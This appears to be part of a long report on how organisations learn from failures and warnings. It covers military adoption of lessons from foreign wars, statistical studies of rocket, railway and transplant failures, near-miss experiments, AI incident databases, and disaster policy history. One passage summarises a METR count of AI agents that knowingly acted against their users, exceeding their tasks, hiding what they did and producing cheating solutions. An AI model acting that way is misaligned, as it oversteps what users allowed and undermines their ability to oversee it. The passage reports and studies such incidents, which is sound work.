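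Griffin also describes a finding from Sergio Catignani's study of the British army in Afghanistan. When soldiers in the field solve a problem well by themselves, staff at headquarters may feel less need to change anything, and the solution can disappear when those soldiers go home.

*Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996), edited by the historians Williamson Murray and Allan Millett, has the best design of these studies. Each of its seven case studies compares how three countries handled one problem, such as armoured warfare or submarines. The countries had access to much the same technology, so differences between them are easier to trace to the militaries themselves. Murray and Millett found no single cause of success, but they stress having a specific problem to solve and studying past wars honestly.

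Germany set up dozens of committees to examine the First World War soon after losing it, while the British army waited until 1932 to do the same. The US Marine Corps provides one of the best recorded examples of learning from another military's failure. It had suffered no comparable defeat, but it expected to have to seize islands in the Pacific, so it studied Britain's failed landing at Gallipoli in 1915 and worked out how such a landing might succeed.

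France is a difficult case for the view that honest study predicts change. Its army also studied the First World War in detail, but it concentrated on battles that favoured tightly controlled attacks. This selectivity is easy to see after the defeat of 1940, but in 1930 the work would have looked quite thorough, so "honest study" is hard to use as a predictor.

### The cost of adopting something new

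Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory is about the innovation more than the army. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of Horowitz's 2010 book, the theory predicts how widely an innovation will spread from how much money it takes and how much an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both money and change, so most navies never adopted them and instead bought submarines and missiles to threaten them, or relied on the United States. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require less reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs little but disrupts a group that has trained its members to survive and fight again. The Provisional IRA in Ireland and ETA in the Basque Country never adopted it, while al-Qaeda, a younger group, did.

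There are enough terrorist groups to study statistically, and Horowitz analysed 233 of them and found that older groups were less likely to adopt suicide bombing. *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (Gilli and Gilli, 2015) disputes this finding. Horowitz counted each group's age from its founding to 2006, so a group that existed only in 1983 counted as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 were founded after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These 18 may have adopted it because they had seen it work, rather than because they were flexible.

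More generally, Gilli and Gilli object that Horowitz treated every group that did not adopt suicide bombing as unable to, when some may not have wanted to. They assumed that a group has more reason to use suicide attacks if it faces an army with many armoured vehicles. Once they allowed for this, Horowitz's main variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models. Horowitz replied that most suicide bombers attack fixed targets, so armoured vehicles are a poor measure of the incentive. Gilli and Gilli do accept that organisational difficulties have slowed the spread of drone warfare.

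The US Air Force was able to build aircraft shelters at the air bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan but chose to spend the money on other things. Shelters use old technology and require no new units or careers, and even a large one should cost far less than an E-3, so Horowitz's theory implies that the Air Force could have adopted them easily.

### Scoring the American cases

These studies and the earlier case histories suggest seven features that might predict whether a military will act on a warning. The table scores American responses to five foreign wars. The columns for 1854–56, 1904–05 and 1973 cover the army, and the column for 1936–39 covers the Air Corps and close air support. Interceptor drones and aircraft shelters have separate columns because their outcomes differed. "Recent failure" means any major military failure in the previous ten years.

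| Feature | 1854–56 | 1904–05 | 1936–39 | 1973 | 2022–26, interceptors | 2022–26, shelters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with existing doctrine | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Sponsor with authority and budget | Until 1857 | No | No | Yes | Late | No |
| Protected careers for advocates | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Outside pressure | Until 1857 | No | Little | Yes | Yes | Some |
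| Low disruption | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Direct access to the combatants | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Recent failure of its own | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Lasting change** | Little | No | No | Yes | Too early to say | Little |

Direct access to a foreign war does not predict whether an army will act on its lessons. Yang notes that American observers inspected Port Arthur after the siege and watched the battle of Mukden from the front lines, yet their army made no major change. The American officers who went to Israel in 1973 arrived after the fighting, and their army rewrote its doctrine. Good access probably improves the quality of the lessons, but it doesn't ensure that an army will use them.

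Low disruption does not distinguish them either, because shelters were the least disruptive remedy in the table. It may have more effect on how quickly a military adopts a remedy. The army did not have to reorganise itself to use interceptors, which helps explain why it bought them quickly once it had decided to.

Whether recent failure predicted change depends on how failure is defined. If any lost war counts, both cases are a "yes", since the army had just lost in Vietnam when it studied the 1973 war, and the United States had just lost in Afghanistan when Russia invaded Ukraine. If only failure at the same task counts, 1973 becomes a "no", because Vietnam was not a tank war. Interceptors are then a "yes" from January 2024, when a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan, but the large order still came more than two years later. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Innovation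 or Inertia* describes a similar response to Iraq, where the Pentagon worked to get better at fighting insurgents after struggling against them, but its priorities remained remarkably resistant to change. A military's own failure seems to make change more likely, but not to be enough by itself.

Outside pressure predicts change slightly better. It was strong in 1973 and absent or weak in two of the clearest failures. But Congress and Ukraine were pressing the Pentagon well before 2026, which fits Rosen's view that outsiders speed up change more often than they start it.

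The table cannot show whether career paths predict change, although Rosen considers them the most important feature. Careers could be scored clearly only in the one successful case, in which General Starry visited Israel and later ran the army's doctrine command. Historians study reformers' careers after a reform has worked, but seldom trace the careers of officers whose reports led to no change. Career paths may also result from change, since an army that promotes drone officers has already decided to take drones seriously.

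This leaves fit with doctrine and a sponsor, which were both fully present only in 1973. Fit is hard to interpret because a lesson that fits doctrine perfectly requires no change, as with the US Navy in 1905. The army in 1973 had to change its methods but not its goal, which may be the easiest kind of change to get. The score for shelters is also debatable. Shelters contradict no doctrine, so someone could reasonably score them "yes", and 1973 would then no longer be the only case with full fit.

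Having a sponsor is almost part of the outcome, since change can't happen until somebody with authority and a budget decides on it. A sponsor should therefore count as a predictor only if they were in place before the warning arrived. DePuy's command and Jefferson Davis both were, but Davis left office too early to act on most of the reports. An organisation therefore seems to need a sponsor who is in place before the warning and stays long enough to act on the findings.

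These two features also tend to occur together, because senior people like to sponsor ideas that suit their plans. To separate them we would need cases with one and not the other. Kennedy's campaign for counterinsurgency comes close. It had the most powerful sponsor in the country but fitted badly with what the army wanted to do, and little changed. This single case suggests that a sponsor outside the service cannot make up for a poor fit, but it does not show whether a determined general could.

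### How much six columns can show

With one clear success, some features will match the outcome by luck. Suppose that seven features had no influence and that each was present in just one of the six columns, chosen at random. The chance that at least one would be present in the successful case is 72% (1 − (5/6)⁷), and the chance that two or more would be is 33%. Two features being fully present only in 1973 is therefore weak evidence by itself. The last two columns also come from the same war, so there are fewer than six separate cases.

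Hindsight makes this worse, because anyone who fills in the table knows that the army changed after 1973 and will find it easier to see a strong sponsor there. Comparing services that watched the same war would remove some of the other differences. Robert Tomlinson makes this comparison in a book, reviewed by Air University, on how the US Army, Navy and Air Force learned from the 1973 war.

The best protection against hindsight is a prediction made before the outcome. In June 2022, four months into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Barno and Bensahel warned in *The Other Big Lessons That the U.S. Army Should Learn from Ukraine* that the army might miss the most important lessons. They reasoned, according to RealClearWorld's *Big Lessons for the U.S. Army From Ukraine* (2022), that the army could too easily ignore lessons that threatened its new doctrine and expensive investments.

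They were largely right. The army's college identified lessons in studies of the war's first year, its second (*A Long Hard Year*) and its third (Bolton and Nagl's *Innovation and Adaptation*), but the army did not announce until 2026 that it would redevelop its drone doctrine. The neglect of shelters fits their prediction less well, since shelters threatened nobody's doctrine. Predicting that a large army will be slow is also fairly safe, so their success counts for less than correctly predicting which lessons it would adopt.

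Some of the delay may also reflect disagreement about how soon to draw lessons from a war. War Room (2024), an online journal of the US Army War College, contrasts two positions. William Owen argues that drawing lessons from incomplete information about an unfinished war is problematic. Crombe and Nagl want the army to use the war to shape its training and doctrine immediately.

### Costly changes in the wrong direction

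The US Army's experience in the 1950s supports Owen's caution. The army reorganised its divisions for a war fought with small nuclear weapons, giving each "Pentomic" division five battle groups that were meant to spread out and survive a nuclear attack. *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) reports that the battle groups were too small for prolonged combat, their command posts were too scattered to direct them, and the nuclear weapons proved politically unusable. By Plummer's account, the episode took nearly a decade and left the army less ready for the missions it actually had.

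The Pentomic division shows that a powerful sponsor and outside pressure can bring about a bad change as readily as a good one. It would have scored well on several of the features in the table. Its sponsor was General Maxwell Taylor, the army's chief of staff, and the pressure came from President Eisenhower, who was cutting the army's budget in favour of nuclear forces. The army was also competing with the air force for money and a nuclear role. But there was no evidence from combat to support the change, because nobody had ever fought a nuclear battle.

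The army made a similar mistake in the early 2000s with Future Combat Systems, a plan to rebuild its units around networked vehicles, sensors and robots. The technology did not mature, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009. Plummer puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars.

An army can also go wrong by learning from a real war. Before the Chaco War, Bolivia had almost three times Paraguay's population, as well as oil money and German advisers, and it imitated the leading armies of the day. Isaacson and colleagues report that it concluded from the First World War that an attacker needs massive superiority in numbers, and it planned a slow advance between fortified bases, supported by tanks and aircraft. But the Chaco was a vast, dry plain with few roads, nothing like the Western Front. Paraguay could not afford to copy anyone. It bought mortars, mounted many of them on trucks,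 and sent out companies of infantry to attack Bolivia's long supply lines. About 80,000 Bolivians and 50,000 Paraguayans died, and Bolivia lost the whole territory.

Plummer's list consists mostly of changes that went wrong, so it cannot be used to estimate how often reform is a mistake. Plummer even criticises AirLand Battle, the most successful doctrine in the table, for relying on assumptions that applied only to Europe.

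But the failures do show why an army should hesitate longer over changes that are hard to reverse. It took years to undo the Pentomic division, whereas a commander can put unwanted drones in storage. When the US military was developing guided missiles and could not tell which would work, it paid for several prototypes and put off buying in bulk. Rosen recommends this approach for uncertain technology in general. Plummer wants the Pentagon to treat AI similarly, with field trials and independent attempts to break each system before it reorganises units around that system. AI models have improved a great deal since Plummer wrote, which strengthens the case for running the trials soon.

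An army that runs such trials while it waits is not neglecting a warning. This does not excuse the US Air Force's delay over aircraft shelters, which needed no trials.

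## Statistics and experiments on learning from accidents and near misses

Rocket failures and train derailments are far more common than cases of armies observing foreign wars, so researchers can count what happened after many of them instead of comparing half a dozen cases. Psychologists can also run experiments in which only some participants hear about a near miss. These studies include organisations that never had a famous disaster, which removes some of the hindsight bias, but they have their own statistical problems.

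### Rockets, railways and medicines

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, asked whether organisations that launch rockets into orbit learn more from failure or from success. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' summary of the study, *Making the Most of Failure*. They measured learning by how the chance of a failed launch changed with an organisation's record. Organisations that had already had a failure were less likely to have another than those that had never had one. Madsen and Desai found little sign of learning from success, though they said it might occur in other industries.

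They also estimated how fast the lessons faded. After a year, an organisation still had 89% of what it had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what it had learned from a success. If the loss continues at the same rate, half the knowledge from a failure is gone after about six years, and half the knowledge from a success after about eight months. Challenger and Columbia were lost seventeen years apart, and at the rate for failures an organisation would lose 86% of what it had learned in that time.

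Madsen and Desai also found that the size of a failure affected how much organisations learned from it, and that organisations were poor at learning from small failures and near misses. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports Desai's explanation that NASA did so little about the foam strike of October 2002 because the mission had succeeded. After the loss of Columbia, investigators recommended 29 changes.

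Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, studied how the largest American freight railroads learned from their own accidents and from other railroads' accidents between 1975 and 2001. They measured learning by the cost of accidents per mile operated. When a railroad's accident rate was far from its "aspiration level" (roughly the rate its managers expected to achieve), it benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads than when the rate was close to that level.

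This fits March's distinction between refining what an organisation already does and searching for something new. It also suggests that companies learn least from others' experience when their own safety record is about what they expected, which is probably true of most companies in most years. One weakness is the use of accident costs as the measure, since a few very expensive wrecks can dominate a railroad's total.

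A railroad may also improve after someone else's accident without having studied it. *My Accident or Yours?*, a later chapter by Dahlin and Baum, separates four routes from an accident to a change. A railroad can analyse its own accidents, copy what another railroad did after an accident, adopt an outside investigator's recommendations, or obey a new regulation. *No Firm Is an Island* (Madsen and Desai, 2018) similarly argues that, across industries, outside bodies draw their own lessons from a serious failure and press companies to act on them. If a regulator orders every railroad to fit a new device after a wreck, accident costs may fall everywhere, and the data will look as if every railroad had learned.

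Railroads have been less keen to learn from near misses. Kelley (2025) reported that American railroads were shunning a federal programme for reporting close calls, even though more than 1,000 trains a year had derailed in the previous decade. NASA runs the programme as an independent third party, as it does an equivalent scheme for aviation that has been imitated in more than a dozen countries.

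In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler argue from a study of drug makers that a serious error pushes a company towards safety, but that its attention gradually shifts back to other aims, leaving it open to another error. On this account, forgetting is part of a cycle, and a reform is most at risk in the quiet years that follow it.

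But chance produces a similar pattern. Suppose a company never learns and has a 20% chance of a serious error every year. It will still go at least three years without one about half the time, and when the next error comes, an observer could easily conclude that the company had learned and then forgotten. To distinguish learning and forgetting from chance, researchers need evidence that safety work itself rose and fell, such as changes in staff, spending or the kinds of drug a company chose to develop.

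### Learning that appears in random numbers

A more serious problem is that the method used in many of these studies can show learning where there was none. The studies try to predict an organisation's next failure from running totals of its past successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tried this on 1,000 randomly generated sets of 1,000 attempts. Every attempt had a 1% chance of failure, so no learning was possible. In most of the sets, the standard test still showed statistically significant learning from failure.

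A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a company launches eight rockets, and only the fourth and eighth fail. One launch in four failed in each half, so the company did not improve. But among launches with the same number of earlier failures, the one that failed always came last, after the most successes. In the standard calculation, each past success therefore appears to raise the chance of failure by 30 percentage points. Since the overall failure rate did not rise, past failures, the only other factor in the calculation, must offset this effect. Each one appears to cut the chance of failure by 90 points.

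A second problem is that a running total includes every early accident in all the later figures, whereas the usual tests of statistical significance assume that such influences die away. These tests therefore classify too many findings as significant.

Bennett and Snyder list the launch and railroad studies among those that use this kind of model. They did not reanalyse either, and they note that extra controls may reduce the bias. But the launch study's estimates of 89% and 34% come from an additional term in its model, so the same doubt applies to them.

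They then tried both methods on real liver transplants in the United States. With the standard method, each past death within a day of surgery appeared to cut the next patient's risk by 0.17 percentage points. This is not evidence of learning, because the same method showed a cut of 0.35 points in random data. Their own method tests only whether a death changed the outcome of the next few operations at the same hospital. Across more than 111,000 transplants from 1989 to 2011, the risk of death within a day was about 1.1%. It was 0.74 points higher after a death, although this estimate is imprecise.

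This does not prove that hospitals fail to learn. Some of these patients would have died even after perfect surgery, so hospitals had nothing to learn from their deaths. The method also covers only the next ten transplants, so it would not detect the benefit if a hospital spent six months redesigning its procedures. Rocket programmes normally stop to investigate before flying again, so they may well learn more from a failed launch than hospitals do from a failed operation.

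Still, studies of people at work fit the transplant result better than the launch result. Bennett and Snyder cite Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many failures in their organisations were truly blameworthy. Most said 2% to 5%, but they thought that people treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy, and that many failures went unreported as a result. Edmondson and Anita Tucker also studied nurses and concluded that hospitals were not learning from the problems their staff dealt with every day. The industry data give some reason to think that organisations can learn from their own serious failures, but we should not rely on the size of the estimates or on how fast they suggest the lessons fade.

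### How people respond to a lucky escape

Experiments avoid the problem of running totals because the researcher decides who hears about a near miss. The best-known ones are in Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley's 2008 paper, *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. In one, participants, including NASA staff and contractors, judged a fictional manager who had skipped safety checks on a spacecraft because time was short. Some read that the mission succeeded without a problem. Others read that a design flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft could still send its data because it happened to be facing the right way relative to the sun. The rest read that it faced the wrong way and was lost. Participants rated the manager in the near miss about as highly as the one whose mission had no problem, and much higher than the one who lost the spacecraft, although all three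 had made the same decisions.

In another experiment, participants operating a Mars rover had to choose whether to drive on when a severe sandstorm was almost certain. Everyone knew that a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

It is reasonable to take some comfort from the earlier storms. At a 40% risk each time, a rover would survive three storms only 22% of the time, so one that had survived three might be sturdier than its specification. But both groups gave the same 40% when asked about the risk, so the near misses had made people more comfortable with the figure without changing it. NASA's engineers had no such figure for the O-rings, so their safe flights were some evidence of safety, and the experiment probably overstates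 how irrational the engineers were.

Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin showed in 2012 that the way a near miss is described can reverse its effect. They used stories about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more risk the next time if they saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held among people with different amounts of real experience of the hazard.

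Much of the follow-up work comes from the same group of researchers, so independent replications would be valuable. The participants were individuals making hypothetical choices, with no budget or superior to worry about. An organisation may do worse than they did if someone gains from calling a near miss a success. It may do better if a rule requires an investigation regardless of how anyone feels.

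Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley examined American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they improved after accidents, both their own and other airlines'. They also improved after near misses with clear signs of danger, but not after other near misses. The study relates past events to later safety much as the launch study does, so Bennett and Snyder's warning may apply to it too. But its findings match those of the experiments, which do not have that weakness.

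### Counting responses to AI incidents

Aviation also inspired the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Professional investigators examine air crashes, but the database relies on whatever journalists have published. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025, along with 4,743 reports about them. Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response from whoever built or used the system. The paper found 163 tagged reports, covering 48 incidents.

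Only five of the 163 reports met the editors' own definition of an official response, so the figure of 48 overstates how many there were. The rest recorded reactions from victims, schools and politicians, or quotations that journalists or regulators had obtained, often blaming a customer or supplier. One of the five concerned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016, and another concerned historically inaccurate images from Google's Gemini. The companies said they would learn from what had happened, but did not say what they had learned or would do differently.

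Being identifiable did not make a company more likely to respond. The same known organisation had built and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the incidents with a tagged response. Nobody knew who had built or deployed it in 9% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a response. So roughly 15% of the anonymous incidents drew some response, against 4% of those with a single known organisation. Most of the anonymous cases were deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). When fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised, the police investigated and state politicians promised a law. Richards and colleagues think that people mobilised partly because there was nobody to hold responsible.

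A company's response may also depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay offended its users, but when its AI harmed another organisation, it opened an official investigation within a month. When large technology companies harmed their own users, the more substantial responses mostly came after pressure from the authorities. But only seven such incidents had any tagged response, which is too few to establish a pattern.

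A much larger count gives a very different impression. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, took 9,705 entries from this database and two others, one of them run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They used an AI model to list every action taken after each incident, based on one news article per entry. In 6,893 entries, the model found at least one action that they could classify.

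They sorted the actions into 32 types, starting from an existing list of recommended safety measures. The list left out much of what companies and governments do, so they added categories for withdrawing or restricting a product, legal action, financial remedies, and denial. In the three databases, 37% to 42% of the labels fell under the types they added. Of 375 extracted statements that were checked, 87% were faithful to the article.

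| What counts as a response | Source | Incidents or entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official statement volunteered by the developer or deployer | Richards and colleagues | At most 5 of 962 | 0.5% |
| Any report that editors tagged as a response | Richards and colleagues | 48 of 962 | 5% |
| Any reported action by anyone, including a denial | Popchanovska and colleagues | 6,893 of 9,705 | 71% |

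### Why the databases cannot give a true response rate

The three figures differ mainly because they count different things, but a better definition would not make any of them a true rate. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 incidents in a year and companies fix the cause of 200. Journalists cover half of the fixed cases, because a fix makes a better story, and a tenth of the others. A database built from their articles will hold 180 incidents, 100 of them fixed, and show a response rate of 56% when the true rate is 20%. But if companies make most of their fixes quietly and journalists hear of only ten of them, the same 180 incidents will show a rate of 6%. Without knowing what the press missed, we can't tell whether a published rate is too high or too low.

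The press can miss many self-driving car collisions. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, from January 2019 to February 2025. The companies reported at least one collision every month, but the database had no such incidents in 54% of months. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, so the media count accounted for less than 2% of the variation in reported collisions.

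Abraham and colleagues were testing whether incident counts could show how far a type of harm had developed, as health agencies do with epidemics. They defined six phases:

1. No known cases.
2. Rare cases.
3. Rapid growth without effective controls.
4. A persistently high level without effective controls.
5. A persistent but lower level, with controls in place.
6. Rare cases, with controls in place.

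For self-driving cars, the phase based on the media count matched the phase based on California's reports in 15% of months, when chance alone would give about 10%. In the media-based series, risk seemed to return to normal within 6 to 12 months of the fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and the fatal Uber crash in 2018. That could mean companies became safer or journalists lost interest.

Deepfakes have no equivalent of California's reports. After allowing for public attention and the popularity of the software, Abraham and colleagues found that the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the next 43 months. Their formal rules put this in the fifth phase, but they chose the fourth because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the harm. That choice is sensible, but it shows how much the label depends on judgement. They also credit a TikTok policy of August 2020 with a large fall in risk,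 but very few incidents were recorded then, so this is weak evidence that the policy worked. They conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the counts as one source among several.

Even a complete count of incidents can't show whether a technology is becoming more dangerous without a measure of how much people use it. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) reports that the OECD's monitor recorded about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and over 500 a month by late 2023. AI could have become more dangerous over that period, or people could have used it more and journalists written about it more. Past responses can also affect how many incidents people report. In the paper's simulation, supervisors who dealt with the most serious risks first mostly acted on experts' reports, which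 could discourage ordinary users from reporting problems.

### METR's count of AI agents that overstepped

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a count by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, depends much less on the press. It lists 44 cases in which AI agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR collected them for a report that The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* dates to May 2026. In 25 of the cases, the agent both went beyond its task and tried to hide something. In five, it took steps that might have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its own logs, so METR judges that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

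That reassurance applies only to the incidents on the list. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe ones that companies missed or kept to themselves.

The 44 cases also do not show how often models misbehave or what the labs changed afterwards, though they are good evidence that such misbehaviour occurs. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, chosen as the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions it found. Companies shared two more anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models. An AI lab that publishes more about its models' misbehaviour will have more entries, so using the list to rank labs by safety would penalise the most open one. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the cases more relevant to ordinary use.

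### Why a public response is not uptake

A public response usually comes too early to show lasting change. Popchanovska and colleagues used only the first article linked to each incident, so they would normally miss a reform that took a year, or not see that a company had abandoned one after six months. They did not check whether anyone had carried out the reported actions, and engineers' internal fixes rarely appear in the news.

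One of their examples is an article about disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app, from which the model extracted nine actions. YouTube apologised, removed more than 50 channels and stopped running advertisements on 3.5 million videos. It also said that it acts quickly when it discovers inappropriate content. All nine actions count as responses, but that statement only describes what YouTube says it already does. Removing the channels dealt only with those channels, and uptake would require a lasting change in how YouTube chose videos for children.

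Detroit's police came closer to uptake. After three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, they changed their rules for using facial recognition but continued to defend the technology. Whether this counts as uptake depends on whether officers followed the new rules, and for how long.

METR wants independent researchers to investigate the worst AI agent incidents. According to The Decoder, they would look for causes in a model's training and assess whether the developer's planned remedy would address them. This could take weeks or months and still wouldn't show whether the remedy lasted. California's collision reports are more useful for checking that, because companies must keep filing them after press coverage ends. If a company changes its software after a crash, anyone can compare its collisions per mile before and after the change, and check again three years later.

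## Policy histories: disasters that did and did not change the law

Some disasters lead to rules as durable as California's collision-reporting rules, but many lead to little more than an inquiry. Political scientists have two standard explanations for the difference, one by John Kingdon and one by Thomas Birkland.

### Kingdon's policy window

Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* describes three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, experts and campaigners work out proposals, sometimes years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and the balance of power between parties. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon calls people who work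 to get their proposals through the window "policy entrepreneurs".

The theory grew out of the "garbage can" model that March published with two colleagues in 1972. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) quotes the model's description of organisations as containing "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". A disaster may therefore lead to a reform that somebody already wanted for other reasons.

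A disaster usually changes the law only if a proposal already exists. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often moves to another problem before officials can consider their options from scratch, and that most policy windows close unused. If a disaster holds a legislature's attention for nine months, a bill that takes two years to draft will come too late, but one that has been stuck in committee for five years needs only votes.

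The theory is easy to apply too loosely. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count 334 articles that applied it from 2014 to 2022 in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, and acknowledge the criticism that these researchers share a vocabulary but not definitions. If we infer that the politics were favourable because a law passed, the theory can't predict which laws will pass, since it would fit any law that did. A proper test would identify the proposal and its supporters before the disaster.

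### Birkland on turning attention into change

Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event", but used it for almost anything that drew attention to a problem, including a policymaker's personal experience. In 1997, Birkland narrowed it to a sudden, fairly rare and widely known event that harms a particular place or group and draws policymakers' attention to a problem. Under his definition, officials and the public also learn of the event at almost the same time. He calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

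Attention to a disaster may not lead to policy change. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also get a great deal of attention but seldom change policy, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. A single event is less likely to create an opportunity for policy change than a series of similar ones.

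In Birkland's *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, official responses fall into five patterns:

- The law changes with no real attempt to learn, as with the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001.
- An incomplete inquiry states the obvious or protects officials, as with the White House report on Hurricane Katrina.
- Policy changes, but the changes have little to do with the inquiry. The Department of Homeland Security came into being two days before the commission on the 2001 attacks.
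- A careful inquiry leads to no change, as with some aviation accidents.
- A careful inquiry leads to changes based on its findings, as when NASA began inspecting heat shields much more closely after Columbia.

Birkland counts only the last of these as real policy learning, and calls reports from the first three "fantasy learning documents". His view is compatible with Kingdon's if most of the learning happens before the event. A law has to pass quickly, while the window is open, which leaves no time to learn from the event itself. But a bill based on ten years of research into oil spills can pass soon after a spill and still be a good one.

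Even a well-founded law may change little. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* examines American efforts at mitigation, or reducing damage from future disasters through measures such as stricter building codes. Congress put more emphasis on mitigation in laws passed in 1988, 1993 and 2000, and one study estimated that each dollar spent on mitigation saves four dollars. Yet from 1988 to mid-1996, the main mitigation programme spent less than 2% of what went to general disaster relief, and communities could get the money only after a disaster. Birkland concludes that officials had not changed their behaviour, because generous relief won them more political support than mitigation did.

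The end of Project Impact suggests that a disaster programme needs a legal mandate and local support to last. The Federal Emergency Management Agency started the programme in 1997 to help communities prepare for disasters. Supporters credited it with limiting the damage in Seattle from an earthquake in February 2001, but the Bush administration ended it that same year. According to Birkland, this was easy because the agency's director had created the programme without a mandate from Congress, and few local supporters fought for it.

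Organised supporters may also explain why, in Birkland's lecture slides, several earthquakes changed state policy but only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, had as much influence. California's engineers and seismologists had spent decades pressing for safer buildings, so they had proposals ready after each earthquake.

### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979, mechanical failures and operator mistakes caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier. The accident was close to a near miss, and many Americans saw it as a disaster that had almost happened. Seeing near misses this way made people more careful in Tinsley's experiments.

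The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reform operator training, emergency planning and control-room design. By December 1979 the electricity companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and compares their performance so that the companies can press the worst performers to improve. The companies had good reason to police each other, because another accident at any plant might have closed all the plants. Companies had begun cancelling reactors before 1979 as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed, so the accident does not fully explain the end of American reactor building.

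Other countries sent observers and revised their training and emergency plans, but they did not negotiate a treaty. The radiation had not crossed a border, and American regulators could correct the faults themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, began offering voluntary safety reviews in 1982. It also issued voluntary guidelines on warning other countries of an accident and helping countries after one.

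Those guidelines became useful when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later and Sweden demanded an explanation. No general treaty had obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours. Five months after the explosion, on 26 September, IAEA members adopted two conventions, one on early notification of accidents and one on emergency assistance.

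The IAEA made this speed possible. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade it to join a new forum during the Cold War, and the agency's staff knew both nuclear engineering and treaty drafting. But the conventions also required little of the countries that signed them, and neither required anyone to make a reactor safer. Countries adopted a binding convention on nuclear safety only in 1994, and it relies on them reviewing each other's reports, with no penalties. Reactor operators had formed a world association in 1989, modelled partly on INPO.

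The Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but IAEA members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Much of the fallout landed in the Pacific, and the duty to warn neighbours already existed. Switzerland proposed a binding rule on upgrading older reactors, but countries including the United States and Russia opposed it, and in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration. The largest changes were national. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator and kept most of its reactors shut for years, and Germany decided to close all of its reactors.

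### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but the chemical industry resisted wider controls. In March 1985 the United Nations Environment Programme secured a convention that committed countries to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

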